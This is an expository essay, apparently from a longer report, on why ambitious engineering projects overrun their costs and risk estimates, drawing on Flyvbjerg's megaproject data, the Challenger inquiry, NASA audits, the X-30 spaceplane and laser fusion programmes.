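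In *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth*, Lorell, Payne and Mehta (2017) also looked at four Air Force programmes with low cost growth. With one possible exception, a communications satellite programme, these had few of the features found in the six with high cost growth. That strengthens the case that the features contribute to cost growth, but the four programmes were also much smaller, simpler and less demanding. Three of them had smaller development estimates than the six, the exception being an upgrade of the C-5 transport aircraft. Ten programmes are too few to separate the effect of unready technology from that of size and complexity, which usually accompany it because the military tends to want new technology for its most ambitious weapons.

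Cost growth also depends on the estimate it is measured from, and the programme has a lot of influence over that estimate. Suppose two identical fighters each cost $15 billion to develop. One office asks for $14 billion and the other, using optimistic assumptions, asks for $10 billion. Recorded growth is 7% for the first and 50% for the second, although the engineering went equally well. If the people who take on immature technology also submit the most optimistic budgets, GAO's comparison reflects both the difficulty of the work and the optimism of the budget.

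Overruns were also concentrated in a few programmes. Three space programmes and the F-35A fighter accounted for 95% of the cost growth in the Air Force's continuing major programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs' Cost Growth*. The average overrun for the whole group is therefore a poor guide to the overrun on a typical programme.

### Roads, software and power stations

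Flyvbjerg has found the same concentration in large projects outside the military. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Railways overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects of many types. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), in *How Big Things Get Done*, give the averages, along with the share of projects that overran by at least half:

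| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Defence | 53% | 21% | 253% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Cost overruns on information technology projects have a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The worst 18% of projects overran by 447% on average, which alone adds 80 percentage points to the overall average. Since that average is 73%, the other 82% of projects must have finished about 9% under budget on average. A manager who has run five ordinary software projects could therefore believe that they usually come in on budget, but a contingency of 10% or 20% would cover little of a 447% overrun.

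These databases sort projects by type, not by how ready the technology was, so they can't be used to test the claim about unready technology directly. They do show that projects can overrun badly even with established technology. The Olympic Games need stadiums, roads and housing but no new technology, yet they overran more than anything else in the table. Nuclear power stations also overran badly, though they have produced electricity since the 1950s. Flyvbjerg and Gardner think solar farms do well because they consist of many identical panels, which gives builders constant practice, while a stadium or a reactor is usually built on site and is close to a one-off.

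*Beyond Economies of Scale* (Sovacool and colleagues, 2025), a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, found a similar order. The average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear power stations cost about twice their estimates, while solar farms and transmission lines had the best record. The risk of overrunning rose sharply above about 1,560 megawatts. RAND had found almost no effect of size in chemical plants, but it measured output, not cost, and few chemical plants are as large as a big power station.

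Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, criticised Flyvbjerg's 2002 transport study on two main grounds. They objected to measuring overruns from an early estimate, made before engineers had finished the design, because the project then changes as people learn what they need. They also argued that the study had no evidence that planners had lied, since a gap between estimated and final costs doesn't show anyone's motives.

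Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They defended the early estimate as the right baseline because decision-makers had it when they chose to build. They accepted that scope changes, bad ground and complexity are real problems, but argued that planners should expect them and that the underlying cause of overruns is that planners keep underestimating them.

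The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate is the baseline. In the chemical plants RAND studied, the average overrun was about 28% measured from the preliminary estimate, but only about 8% from the last one. For judging whether somebody committed too early, Flyvbjerg's argument for an early baseline is better, because the organisation has usually decided to build by the time the later estimate exists. GAO's first full estimate is an early baseline.

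On motives, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have the stronger point, because the simulation of Swedish road and rail projects produced persistent overruns without any deception.

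## What engineers and managers inside projects have said

Records of finished projects show that early estimates are usually too low, but they do not show what the people who made and approved those estimates believed. Evidence of that comes mostly from memos, inquiries, interviews and surveys. In many of these, the people who approve a project think the technology is much nearer to working, or much safer, than the people who build it do.

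### Paper reactors

In 1953 Hyman Rickover headed the naval reactors branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and his team was testing a prototype submarine reactor. Officials without technical training had to decide the future of atomic power, and they kept hearing claims that contradicted one another. Rickover (1953), in *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*, an editorial for a reactor engineering journal, blamed a failure to tell academic reactors from practical ones. In slightly shortened form, his lists were:

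| Academic reactor | Practical reactor |
|---|---|
| Simple, small, light and cheap | Complicated, large, heavy and very expensive |
| Quick to build | Slow to build, and already late |
| Needs almost no development, because most parts are on sale | Needs a great deal of development on parts that look trivial, especially to stop corrosion |
| Suits many purposes | (No equivalent) |
| Exists only as a study | Under construction now |

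Rickover thought academic designers were sincere but spoke with great confidence because they had never had to build their reactors and did not know the difficulties. He said they also had more time to write reports and talk to officials than people who had built reactors, who "speak less and worry more".

If that is right, officials can be misled without being overconfident. Suppose five engineers who have built reactors each expect a new one to take eight years, and five who have not each expect three. Each builder writes one report, and each of the others writes four. An official who gives all 25 reports equal weight will expect four years, which is half the true time if the builders are right.

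Rickover's lists don't help distinguish a bad design from an unfinished one, since every working reactor was once an academic reactor. He also had a stake in the argument, because the academic designs competed with the kind his team was building. People still quote the editorial against new designs. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs*, for example, quotes it against molten salt and thorium reactors.

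### One in 100 or one in 100,000

A famous gap between engineers' and managers' estimates concerns safety rather than cost. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in an appendix titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

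The higher figure came from counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

Management's figure was not based on such a record. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an earlier study that estimated the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 40. NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead.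 The Air Force complained that the study's analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on their sponsor's instructions.

In a later account of the investigation, Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then said he was 100% confident, and finally gave 1 in 100,000. He had also trained as an engineer, so a lack of technical education doesn't explain the difference.

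But engineers disagreed with each other. For the same engines, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to that of NASA's management, which was a tenth as high, than to Marshall's, which was about 33 times as high.

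NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Management was therefore wrong about the risk to the whole vehicle. The record is much weaker evidence about the engines, because a booster seal destroyed Challenger and foam that struck the wing destroyed Columbia. Even if the three engineers were right that the engines' risk was 1 in 200, the engines had about an even chance of getting through 135 flights without causing a loss.

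### Survival as a safety margin

The booster seals had leaked and eroded on earlier flights, and officials grew more comfortable with each safe return. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal's radius. In tests, seals had held until they were cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry. The designers had never meant the seals to erode, and nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights.

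Twenty-four safe flights were also very weak evidence of near-perfect safety. If the chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 on each flight, 24 flights in a row will all be safe 79% of the time, so the pessimists also expected that result.

Standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify an engine to run. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set a limit of 1,375 seconds of full-power running, a point at which engineers had already found a crack. Officials then defended the rules by counting only a complete fracture as a failure.

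Feynman thought the way NASA had developed the engine made such problems harder to solve. Engineers usually test the materials for a turbine blade first, then larger parts such as bearings, and finally the whole engine, so they find most serious faults while changes are cheap. The shuttle's designers worked from the top down and put the engine together all at once, with little study of its components beforehand. When a blade cracked, the cause might have been the metal, the oxygen around it, the heat of starting up or vibration at certain speeds, and engineers had to run a complete engine to find out. The designers had planned for the engine to last 55 missions, but one of its pumps needed replacing every three or four missions and another every five or six.

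The shuttle's software was an exception. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system, and a separate group looked for faults as a suspicious customer would. Feynman found that engineers and managers there communicated well and did not relax their standards. The software team worked for the same agency and under the same flight schedule as the engine and booster teams, so NASA's general attitude can't be the only reason the engine and booster teams fooled themselves.

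### The shuttle's promises

In the early 1970s NASA planned to fly the shuttle about 50 times a year, at about $10 million a flight in the money of the time. The shuttle flew four or five times a year on average and never more than nine. The average cost per flight was around $1.5 billion in 2010 dollars, compared with a planned cost of a little over $50 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the $1.5 billion includes development costs, but most of the gap would remain after any adjustment.

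Jones attributes the promises to politics. Congress had given the Apollo Moon programme ample money, so NASA had no need to exaggerate. The shuttle was unpopular, and to save it NASA claimed that it would pay for itself by launching every American satellite. Feynman gave much the same account. His theory was that engineers knew the claims were impossible, and that senior managers knew they had somehow exaggerated but preferred not to hear the details so that they could be more "honest" with Congress. He stressed that this was only a theory, and admitted that many people had told him it was wrong.

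### Eighty-five interviews

For *NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General interviewed 85 people, including current and former heads of NASA and project managers, and collected comments from other staff on an internal blog. It found a "culture of optimism" at every level, from senior management to front-line engineers, which counts against the idea that only managers are too optimistic.

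Every project manager the auditors interviewed called their project a success, including those whose projects had run late and over budget. Nearly all defined success as meeting the technical goals, and none mentioned cost or schedule as an important measure. The auditors then read the plans for seven projects and found that none included success criteria for cost or schedule.

Many managers also spoke of "Hubble psychology", the expectation, learned from the Hubble telescope, that a project over budget will get more money and be forgiven if its science is good. In 1977 NASA expected the telescope to cost $200 million, but it cost about $1.2 billion. Its first pictures were blurred, and astronauts had to repair it in orbit. People now regard it as a national treasure and have largely forgotten the overrun. A manager with this expectation may understand the engineering well, and may be right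 that an overrun won't hurt their career.

Between 2002 and 2004 an independent team wrote eight reports on the Curiosity rover project, four of which questioned its 30% contingency and suggested 50% to 70%. In 2006 another assessment recommended adding $105 million. Project officials followed neither recommendation, and presented the 30% as a strength when they sought approval. In 2007 managers admitted that they were $50 million to $100 million short. The rover missed its 2009 launch, had to wait 26 months for the planets to line up again, and cost $1.77 billion to develop instead of $969 million.

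Even a 70% contingency would probably not have covered that increase, though more money early on might have prevented some of the delay. Officials told the auditors that the success of the two previous Mars rovers had made senior managers trust the project's own estimates over the independent ones. One of the project's estimates was based on using a heat shield material that had flown on earlier missions. Tests showed that it did not suit the larger rover, and replacing it added about $30 million to the cost and delayed the heat shield's delivery by nine months.

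The interviews covered only NASA, and most of the people interviewed had difficulties to explain. Nearly three-quarters named unstable funding as one of their biggest problems. That may be true, but it is also a convenient answer because it places the blame on Congress and NASA headquarters.

### How sure executives are

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because executives make forecasts before anyone knows the answer and have little reason to slant them. The largest, *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market over ten years from senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. Each executive gave a range that should have contained the next year's return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it 36% of the time. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while covering 80% of past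 yearly returns would have required a range of about 42 points.

Financial executives, however, were overconfident without being especially optimistic. The market finished below their ranges 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2% of the time. Managers who approve unready technology, by contrast, are usually too optimistic.

The managers were not obviously worse than engineers, since the software developers Jørgensen and colleagues studied missed about as often. Both groups commonly give ranges that are too narrow, so this kind of overconfidence can't explain why managers are more optimistic than the people who work for them.

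Ben-David and colleagues tried to connect the forecasts to business decisions. In 2007 they asked executives what return they expected on their own companies' investments. The answers implied a typical variation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 37 for the return on capital of public companies. The second figure is only a rough benchmark because it covers whole companies, not single projects. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own projects, and their companies invested slightly more. The researchers could not tell whether overconfidence caused the extra investment. Only 5% to 8% of the people they contacted replied to each survey, though they found no sign that the most confident were more likely to reply.

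### Low forecasts win approval

The rival explanation is that people who submit low forecasts often know the figures are too low. Martin Wachs, a transport planner, studied a small number of urban rail projects and concluded that forecasters had deliberately understated costs. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that their larger sample of 258 transport projects showed the same deliberate understatement. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% above it on average across the whole sample, and the pattern held in different regions and periods. The three researchers added that honest errors should shrink as forecasters gain experience.

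One-sided errors can arise without lying, as the Swedish simulation showed, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote that they had not given final proof of lying. That would require asking many forecasters why they had underestimated.

They suggested a better test would compare projects whose promoters must win approval with projects that receive money anyway. American states get most federal highway money by formula, so their planners gain little from underestimating costs. Promoters of a new railway often have to win a vote. Rail projects did overrun by more than twice as much as road projects, as this theory predicts, but railways also tend to be more complicated, so the comparison can't show whether the theory is right.

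Michael Griffin, then the head of NASA, said in 2008 that proponents of missions had "grossly underestimated" the cost and effort needed to solve technical problems so that they could get their first funding. They did this, he said, because everyone knew that a mission was almost impossible to cancel once it had started. Other people interviewed by NASA's auditors described contractors deliberately bidding low and officials trimming estimates to fit a budget Congress would approve.

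Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo tell a similar story about the Sydney Opera House in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009). The building cost 102 million Australian dollars instead of seven million. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a low budget and started construction before an election. According to Bob Carr, a later premier, Cahill told his staff to get far enough that no successor could stop the project. The architect's son said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. The son was defending his father, but if Cahill rushed to make the project impossible to cancel, he probably expected people to want to cancel it.

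### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations differ mainly in who knows how hard the work is:

| Explanation | Who knows the real difficulty | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest overconfidence | Perhaps nobody, or only people whom managers sincerely disbelieve | Private notes give the same figure as public documents, and the error remains when nothing depends on the answer |
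| Strategic misrepresentation | The people who submit the estimate | Private papers give a higher figure, and estimates fall when approval is at stake |
| Failure to pass on bad news | Engineers, but not senior managers | Warnings stop partway up the organisation, and managers change their minds when they see them |

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes a rule of thumb that honest bias probably dominates in small projects that senior managers ignore, and misrepresentation in large ones that matter politically. The rule fits Hollmann's finding that small plant projects came in slightly under budget while large ones overran, but the rule doesn't show what happened in any one project.

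Challenger offers some support for the third explanation. Senior officials told the commission that they had not known about the seals. Feynman had learned about them in a briefing at another NASA laboratory before the commission first met, and engineers had written letters pleading for help. But some people did pass the news up, including a NASA budget analyst who had told his superior a year earlier that the seals might need an expensive repair.

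The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned against flying below 53°F. The temperature fell to 29°F. NASA officials objected to the warning, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One manager changed his mind after someone urged him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering hat. He had the same information before and after, so better communication alone would not have helped.

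The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first attributed the launch to misconduct, but changed her mind after studying how NASA made decisions. According to Jones, she found that managers had followed the rules and sincerely thought the risk acceptable, because years of small compromises had made seal damage look normal. Their error was honest, but it came from the organisation's habits, not from anyone's temperament.

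For costs, the evidence leans towards misrepresentation or wilful neglect. Written warnings reached the Curiosity managers. The Army's Future Combat Systems managers were warned too, but the documents don't show whether those managers honestly disbelieved the advice or found it inconvenient. Griffin's account suggests that at least some people at NASA knew their figures were too low.

### Accounts written afterwards

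Most of this testimony was given after something had gone wrong. The three engineers who wrote 1 in 200 for Feynman did so soon after Challenger exploded, and they might have given a smaller number a year earlier. NASA's claim that success was "necessarily" almost certain appears in a document from February 1985, before the accident, so hindsight can't have shaped it. The written advice to the Curiosity project also came before the trouble it warned about. Documents written beforehand deserve more weight than memories, because after a failure engineers have a reason to remember being right and managers have a reason to remember being uninformed.

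Warnings that prove wrong are less likely to be recorded, because nobody holds an inquiry into a success. Jones describes one from Apollo, when a NASA analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%. The head of the agency thought such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the analyses. Apollo astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If the analysis had been right, the odds of that would have been about one in ten million. NASA's managers concluded that such calculations were too pessimistic and designed the shuttle without them. Engineers later warned of a 1 in 100 risk and were about right, but their warning would have sounded like the same mistake to a manager who remembered Apollo.

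## Two predictions that failed when measured: the orbital spaceplane and laser fusion

When an optimist and a pessimist disagree about a new technology, a manager often can't tell who is right until somebody measures the quantity they disagree about. Two American programmes, one to fly an aircraft into orbit and one to ignite fusion fuel with a laser, started from encouraging calculations that depended on quantities nobody could yet measure, and the measurements came years after the commitment.

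### An engine that collects its own oxygen

Most of a hydrogen rocket's weight at lift-off is oxygen, so an aircraft that took its oxygen from the air could in principle reach orbit with much less propellant. In a ramjet, the aircraft's speed forces air into the engine, which slows the air to below the speed of sound, burns fuel in it and expels it from the back. Above about five times the speed of sound, slowing the air that much makes it too hot. In a scramjet (supersonic combustion ramjet), the air stays faster than sound all the way through, so the fuel has only about a thousandth of a second to mix and burn.

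Taking in air also creates drag, and the faster the aircraft flies, the closer this drag comes to the engine's thrust. *Facing the Heat Barrier* (Heppenheimer, 2007), a history of very fast flight published by NASA, gives typical figures for three designs, in pounds of force. The last column shows how much of the thrust left after drag would be lost if the engine's total thrust were 5% lower than expected.

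| Speed | Total thrust | Drag from taking in air | Thrust left over | Loss from a 5% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 3 | 123,000 | 54,500 | 68,500 | 9% |
| Mach 6 | 330,000 | 220,000 | 110,000 | 15% |
| Mach 12 | 2,100,000 | 1,950,000 | 150,000 | 70% |

At Mach 12, a shortfall of about 7% would leave no thrust. Any remaining thrust also has to overcome air friction on the aircraft's skin, and a spaceplane has to keep accelerating to about Mach 25.

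### DuPont's design

In the early 1980s Robert Williams, an aerodynamicist at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, asked Anthony duPont whether a scramjet could take an aircraft to orbit in a single stage. DuPont had led the design of an experimental scramjet for NASA in the 1960s. He worked on the problem overnight on a desktop computer and told Williams it was "not impossible". DARPA gave him $30,000 to write a report.

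DuPont's 1984 design weighed 52,650 pounds at take-off, or about 24 tonnes. Fuel made up 54% of that and the payload about 5%. The design had no landing gear, no spare fuel, no rockets to bring it back from orbit, and no allowance for the weight that aircraft normally gain during development. Williams's colleagues corrected these omissions, which raised the weight to 80,000 pounds, but kept duPont's assumptions about drag and engine performance.

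Those assumptions mattered most, and at least one specialist doubted them from the start. Arthur Thomas, who had worked on scramjets at the engine company Marquardt, thought duPont was "optimistic everywhere", including on drag, structural weight and how well each part of the engine worked. He also said duPont was wrong about how much heat air can absorb, which made duPont's engine look much better than Marquardt's. Thomas still joined the team that promoted the idea, because he thought even a version that fell short would be worth having.

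They could also have seen the risk in the record of earlier scramjets. In the 1960s the Air Force paid for a small test vehicle with four scramjets that were supposed to produce 597 pounds of thrust. They produced at most 477 pounds, 20% less, and because most of that thrust went to overcoming drag, the vehicle could not have gained even half the planned speed. The Air Force cancelled it in 1967.

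### From a briefing to a presidential promise

Williams took 150 slides to Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, who approved a $5.5 million study in 1984. Cooper went into a later review sceptical and came out convinced, because the engineers had three or four plausible solutions for each major problem. That is a reasonable test of whether something is possible, but a poor way to estimate how long the solutions will take or how much they will weigh. Cooper had already said that the aircraft could be ready in three years. DuPont proposed a 50,000-pound vehicle in five years for $5 billion.

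General Lawrence Skantze, who ran the Air Force's development programmes, saw a small version of the engine produce thrust on a test stand and supported the project. The Secretary of Defense approved it later in 1985. President Reagan announced it in his State of the Union address in February 1986. He described a "new Orient Express" that could, by the end of the next decade, reach orbit or fly to Tokyo within two hours. The project became the National Aero-Space Plane programme, and its planned test aircraft was the X-30.

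According to Heppenheimer, the Air Force leaders who made the decision did not know much about scramjets, while specialists such as Thomas knew that duPont was optimistic. That fits the idea that managers mistook a feasible technology for a nearly ready one. But the leaders also badly wanted the spaceplane to work, because Reagan's planned missile defence would have needed a great many satellites and the Air Force had lost confidence in the Space Shuttle. It's hard to tell how much of their decision was honest misjudgement and how much was a willingness not to question duPont's optimism.

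### Why no wind tunnel could settle it

Wind tunnels could test a complete scramjet only below Mach 8, about the speed at which a scramjet begins to work properly. Above that speed, engineers could test only small components, and the facilities that reached the highest speeds ran for a few thousandths of a second.

Williams and his colleagues hoped that computers could fill the gap by solving the equations of airflow. He later recalled that after a review in March 1984 they believed they could "compute our way to Mach 25, with high confidence". The equations are exact, but the largest swirls in a turbulent flow can be 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and no computer could simulate them all. Programmers had to use approximations of the turbulence, fitted to earlier experiments. Even for a flat plate, the simplest case, the friction they predicted could be off by up to 10%.

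An even harder problem was predicting where the thin layer of air along the aircraft's skin would change from smooth to turbulent, which greatly increases friction and heating. If designers placed the change too far forward, they would add unnecessary heat protection and make the aircraft too heavy to reach orbit, but if they placed it too far back, the aircraft might burn. At Mach 7, the measured positions varied by a factor of 20. The shuttle flew nearly the same return path dozens of times, and the change occurred at speeds ranging from Mach 6 to Mach 19.

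The programme later built large test engines, but they didn't solve this problem. To reproduce friction correctly, a one-eighth-scale engine needs air eight times as dense as the full-size engine would meet in flight. The tunnel supplied about a fiftieth of the required density.

### How the weight grew

| Design | Take-off weight in pounds | In tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1984 | 52,650 | 24 |
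| Government design, 1986 | 80,000 | 36 |
| Five companies' designs, from 1986 | 175,000 to 375,000 | 79 to 170 |
| Programme design, 1992 | 400,000 | 181 |
| Enlarged version thought able to reach orbit, 1992 | At least 450,000 | 204 |

The 1992 design was still expected to fall about 0.9 km/s short of orbital speed, even though the programme had switched from a polar launch to an easier eastward one that used the Earth's rotation. The version that might reach orbit was more than eight times as heavy as duPont's. By then the programme expected to spend at least $15 billion and to need eight to ten years before the first flight.

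Much of the growth came from lower estimates of engine performance and higher estimates of drag. The government's 1986 design assumed an average exhaust speed of 13.7 km/s and needed to gain 14.3 km/s in total, including losses to drag. Later estimates put the exhaust speed as low as 10.5 km/s and the total as high as 15.8 km/s. In the equation used earlier for a rocket's payload, the first pair leaves 35% of the take-off weight once the fuel is gone, and the second leaves 22%. (The designs themselves allowed 46% and 25%, so these averages are only a rough guide.)

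A small drop in the share of take-off weight left after the fuel is gone can make the aircraft much heavier. Suppose the structure always takes 20% of take-off weight and the crew, equipment and payload weigh 10 tonnes. If 35% of the weight remains after the fuel is gone, those 10 tonnes are 15% of the total, so the aircraft weighs 67 tonnes. If 22% remains, they are 2% of the total, and the aircraft weighs 500 tonnes. If only 20% remains, the structure takes all of it, and no aircraft of any size can carry the 10 tonnes.

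A 1989 expert panel said that fuel would have to make up about 75% of the X-30's weight. Heppenheimer calculated that the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket would also have been about 75% fuel if its tanks had held the slushy hydrogen planned for the X-30. That stage was a bare shell with engines. Reaching the same percentage would be harder for the X-30 because it also needed wings, landing gear, a cockpit and heat protection. The designers made up some of the difference by adding denser propellants, including methane and liquid oxygen.

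The companies' designs also show the danger of picking the best-looking proposal. The five weight estimates for the same aircraft differed by a factor of more than two, which should have suggested that nobody knew what it would weigh. In October 1987 the programme dropped the two heaviest designs, from Boeing and Lockheed, and kept the three lightest. The 1992 design was heavier than any of the five, so the rejected Lockheed estimate of 375,000 pounds was the closest. The government may have had other reasons for its choice.

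Some of the research succeeded. Metallurgists developed a titanium alloy that resisted oxidation about a hundred times better than ordinary aircraft titanium. But duPont's method for boosting the engine at take-off kept falling short of what the design required, and the programme stopped work on it in 1993.

### Cancelled before anyone built it

In 1992 two reviews advised against starting full development. GAO reported that the contractors expected to meet only 17 of the programme's 38 technical milestones by September 1993. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the design would not reach orbit even under optimistic assumptions about the engine and friction. Meanwhile, the Cold War had ended and interest in missile defence had faded. The programme's budget fell from $320 million in 1989 to $60 million in 1994, and the Air Force began shutting it down in January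 1995.

The X-30 therefore fits only part of the claim about overconfident managers. Its managers assumed that a feasible plane was a nearly ready one and promised a date, but the difficulties emerged during research, when changing course was still fairly cheap. The government spent roughly $1.2 billion on it from 1989 to 1994, while building it would have cost $15 billion or more. The reviewers also based their conclusion on calculations, since nobody ever flew an X-30. Heppenheimer judges that the final performance estimates were not very far from the early ones, but the design was so sensitive that modest errors made it unaffordable.

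### What the X-43 flights measured

NASA tested a scramjet in flight ten years later with the X-43, an unmanned aircraft 12 feet long. *Hyper-X Engine Design and Ground Test Program* (Voland, Rock and colleagues, 1998) describes the plan to reuse designs and data from the National Aero-Space Plane and move the technology from the laboratory to flight. NASA required this step before building anything larger.

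A rocket dropped from a bomber carried each X-43 up to speed. The first attempt failed in June 2001 when the rocket broke up. In March 2004 the second X-43 burned hydrogen for about eight seconds at roughly Mach 7 and accelerated while climbing slightly. That November the third ran its engine at Mach 9.65 for 10 to 12 seconds, producing thrust about equal to its drag. Robert Bakos, a vice president of the company that built the engine, said brief tests in a shock tunnel had predicted the flight very well.

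The flights proved that scramjets work and that engineers could predict their thrust at these speeds. But the X-43 had little spare thrust at Mach 9.65, which is less than halfway to Mach 25. A larger aircraft would lose proportionally less thrust to friction. The flights also didn't solve the weight problem that had defeated the X-30. The X-43 had steel skins a quarter of an inch thick and 900 pounds of tungsten in its nose, and its engine survived partly because it ran for only a few seconds. An X-30 would have needed a light structure that could withstand the heat for the whole climb.

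### Squeezing a fuel capsule

Laser fusion also depended on a margin that nobody could measure in advance. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases energy, but the fuel has to be hot, and enough of it has to stay together long enough to burn. At liquid density, burning a third of the fuel would take more than 2.5 kilograms of it, and the explosion would equal about 70,000 tonnes of TNT (Lindl, 1995, *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion*). The mass needed falls with the square of the density. At 400 grams per cubic centimetre, nearly 2,000 times liquid density, a shell of about five milligrams is enough.

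To reach that density, a laser heats the outer layer of a small hollow capsule. The layer boils off outwards and pushes the rest inwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The fuel collides at the centre, where 2% to 5% of it forms a hot spot. If the hot spot ignites, the burning spreads through the colder, denser fuel around it.

Igniting only the centre of the fuel saves a lot of energy. Heating all five milligrams would take about 3 megajoules, but compressing the fuel and heating 2% of it takes about 0.125 megajoules. If only a twentieth of the laser's energy reaches the fuel, heating all of it needs a 60-megajoule laser, and igniting the centre needs a 2.5-megajoule one.

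The capsule has to collapse very evenly. If its radius shrinks by a factor of 35, the surface travels 34 times the final radius, so a push that is 1% weaker on one side leaves that side behind by about a third of the final radius. Lindl puts the limit at about a quarter.

### One kilojoule

John Nuckolls, a weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and three colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 1972 that about one kilojoule of laser energy could get as much energy out of a bare drop of fuel as it put in. They estimated that the much larger gain a power station needs would take about a megajoule.

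By 1995 the estimate for a power station had hardly changed, but the estimate for ignition had risen about a thousandfold, to roughly a megajoule. Lindl explains the increase by how steeply the energy depends on the speed of the collapse:

energy needed ∝ 1 ÷ speed⁵

In detailed simulations, the energy a fusion capsule needs is inversely proportional to about the fifth power of its collapse speed, so a capsule that collapses 10% too slowly needs about 1.7 times as much energy. A simpler model gives the tenth power, which would raise the energy about 2.9 times. The 1972 calculation effectively assumed a collapse about four times faster than the 300 to 400 km/s that researchers later thought possible. At the fifth power, that fourfold error in speed becomes a roughly thousandfold error in energy (4⁵ = 1,024).

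The paper did so because it made two optimistic assumptions. The first was that ripples on the capsule's surface would grow slowly. Thin shells collapse faster, but ripples can tear them apart. By 1974, Livermore's own computer code predicted much faster growth than the paper had assumed. The second was that the capsule could absorb extremely intense laser light. Experiments over the next few years put the limit about thirty to a thousand times lower. Above that limit, the light drives waves in the hot gas around the capsule, and these waves produce fast electrons that heat the fuel too early. Warm fuel is harder to compress, and by the same rule, if its pressure is twice the minimum for its density, the energy needed rises by a factor of about 2.8.

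Looking back in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, Nuckolls (2007) wrote that the one-kilojoule result was very sensitive to instabilities that nobody fully understood. In his first calculations, in 1960, a capsule in a metal case needed about three megajoules. That was much closer to the energy that eventually worked, though he also wrote that the capsule's shell would probably have broken up.

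### A debate about building first

Ray Kidder, who led Livermore's first laser fusion programme, wanted to go slowly because researchers did not understand powerful lasers or how intense light affects matter. Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, at first agreed. Nuckolls and his colleague Lowell Wood wanted to build a 10-kilojoule laser at once. They argued that ten years of the programme would cost several times as much as the laser, so it was better to build the laser and learn faster.

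Nuckolls and Wood won the argument, and government spending on laser fusion grew more than tenfold in three years, to about $30 million a year, according to *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion*, by Nuckolls, Emmett and Wood. Kidder had correctly identified the instabilities as the problem, but Nuckolls and Wood also made a good point, that researchers could study them properly only with a powerful laser. The decision-makers had heard the objections and chose to take the risk.

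### Bigger lasers and later dates

| Laser | Energy | What researchers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, 1970s | 1 to 2 kJ | Fuel compressed to 100 times liquid density | No measurable yield from capsules designed for more than 10 times |
| Shiva, 1970s | 10 kJ | Further compression after Argus | Fast electrons took up to half the absorbed energy; redesigned targets reached 100 times |
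| Nova, 1980s | 200 to 300 kJ planned, 30 kJ built | Ignition | No ignition, but detailed data for the next laser |
| National Ignition Facility, from 2009 | 1.8 MJ designed | Ignition by 2012 | Ignition in 2022 |

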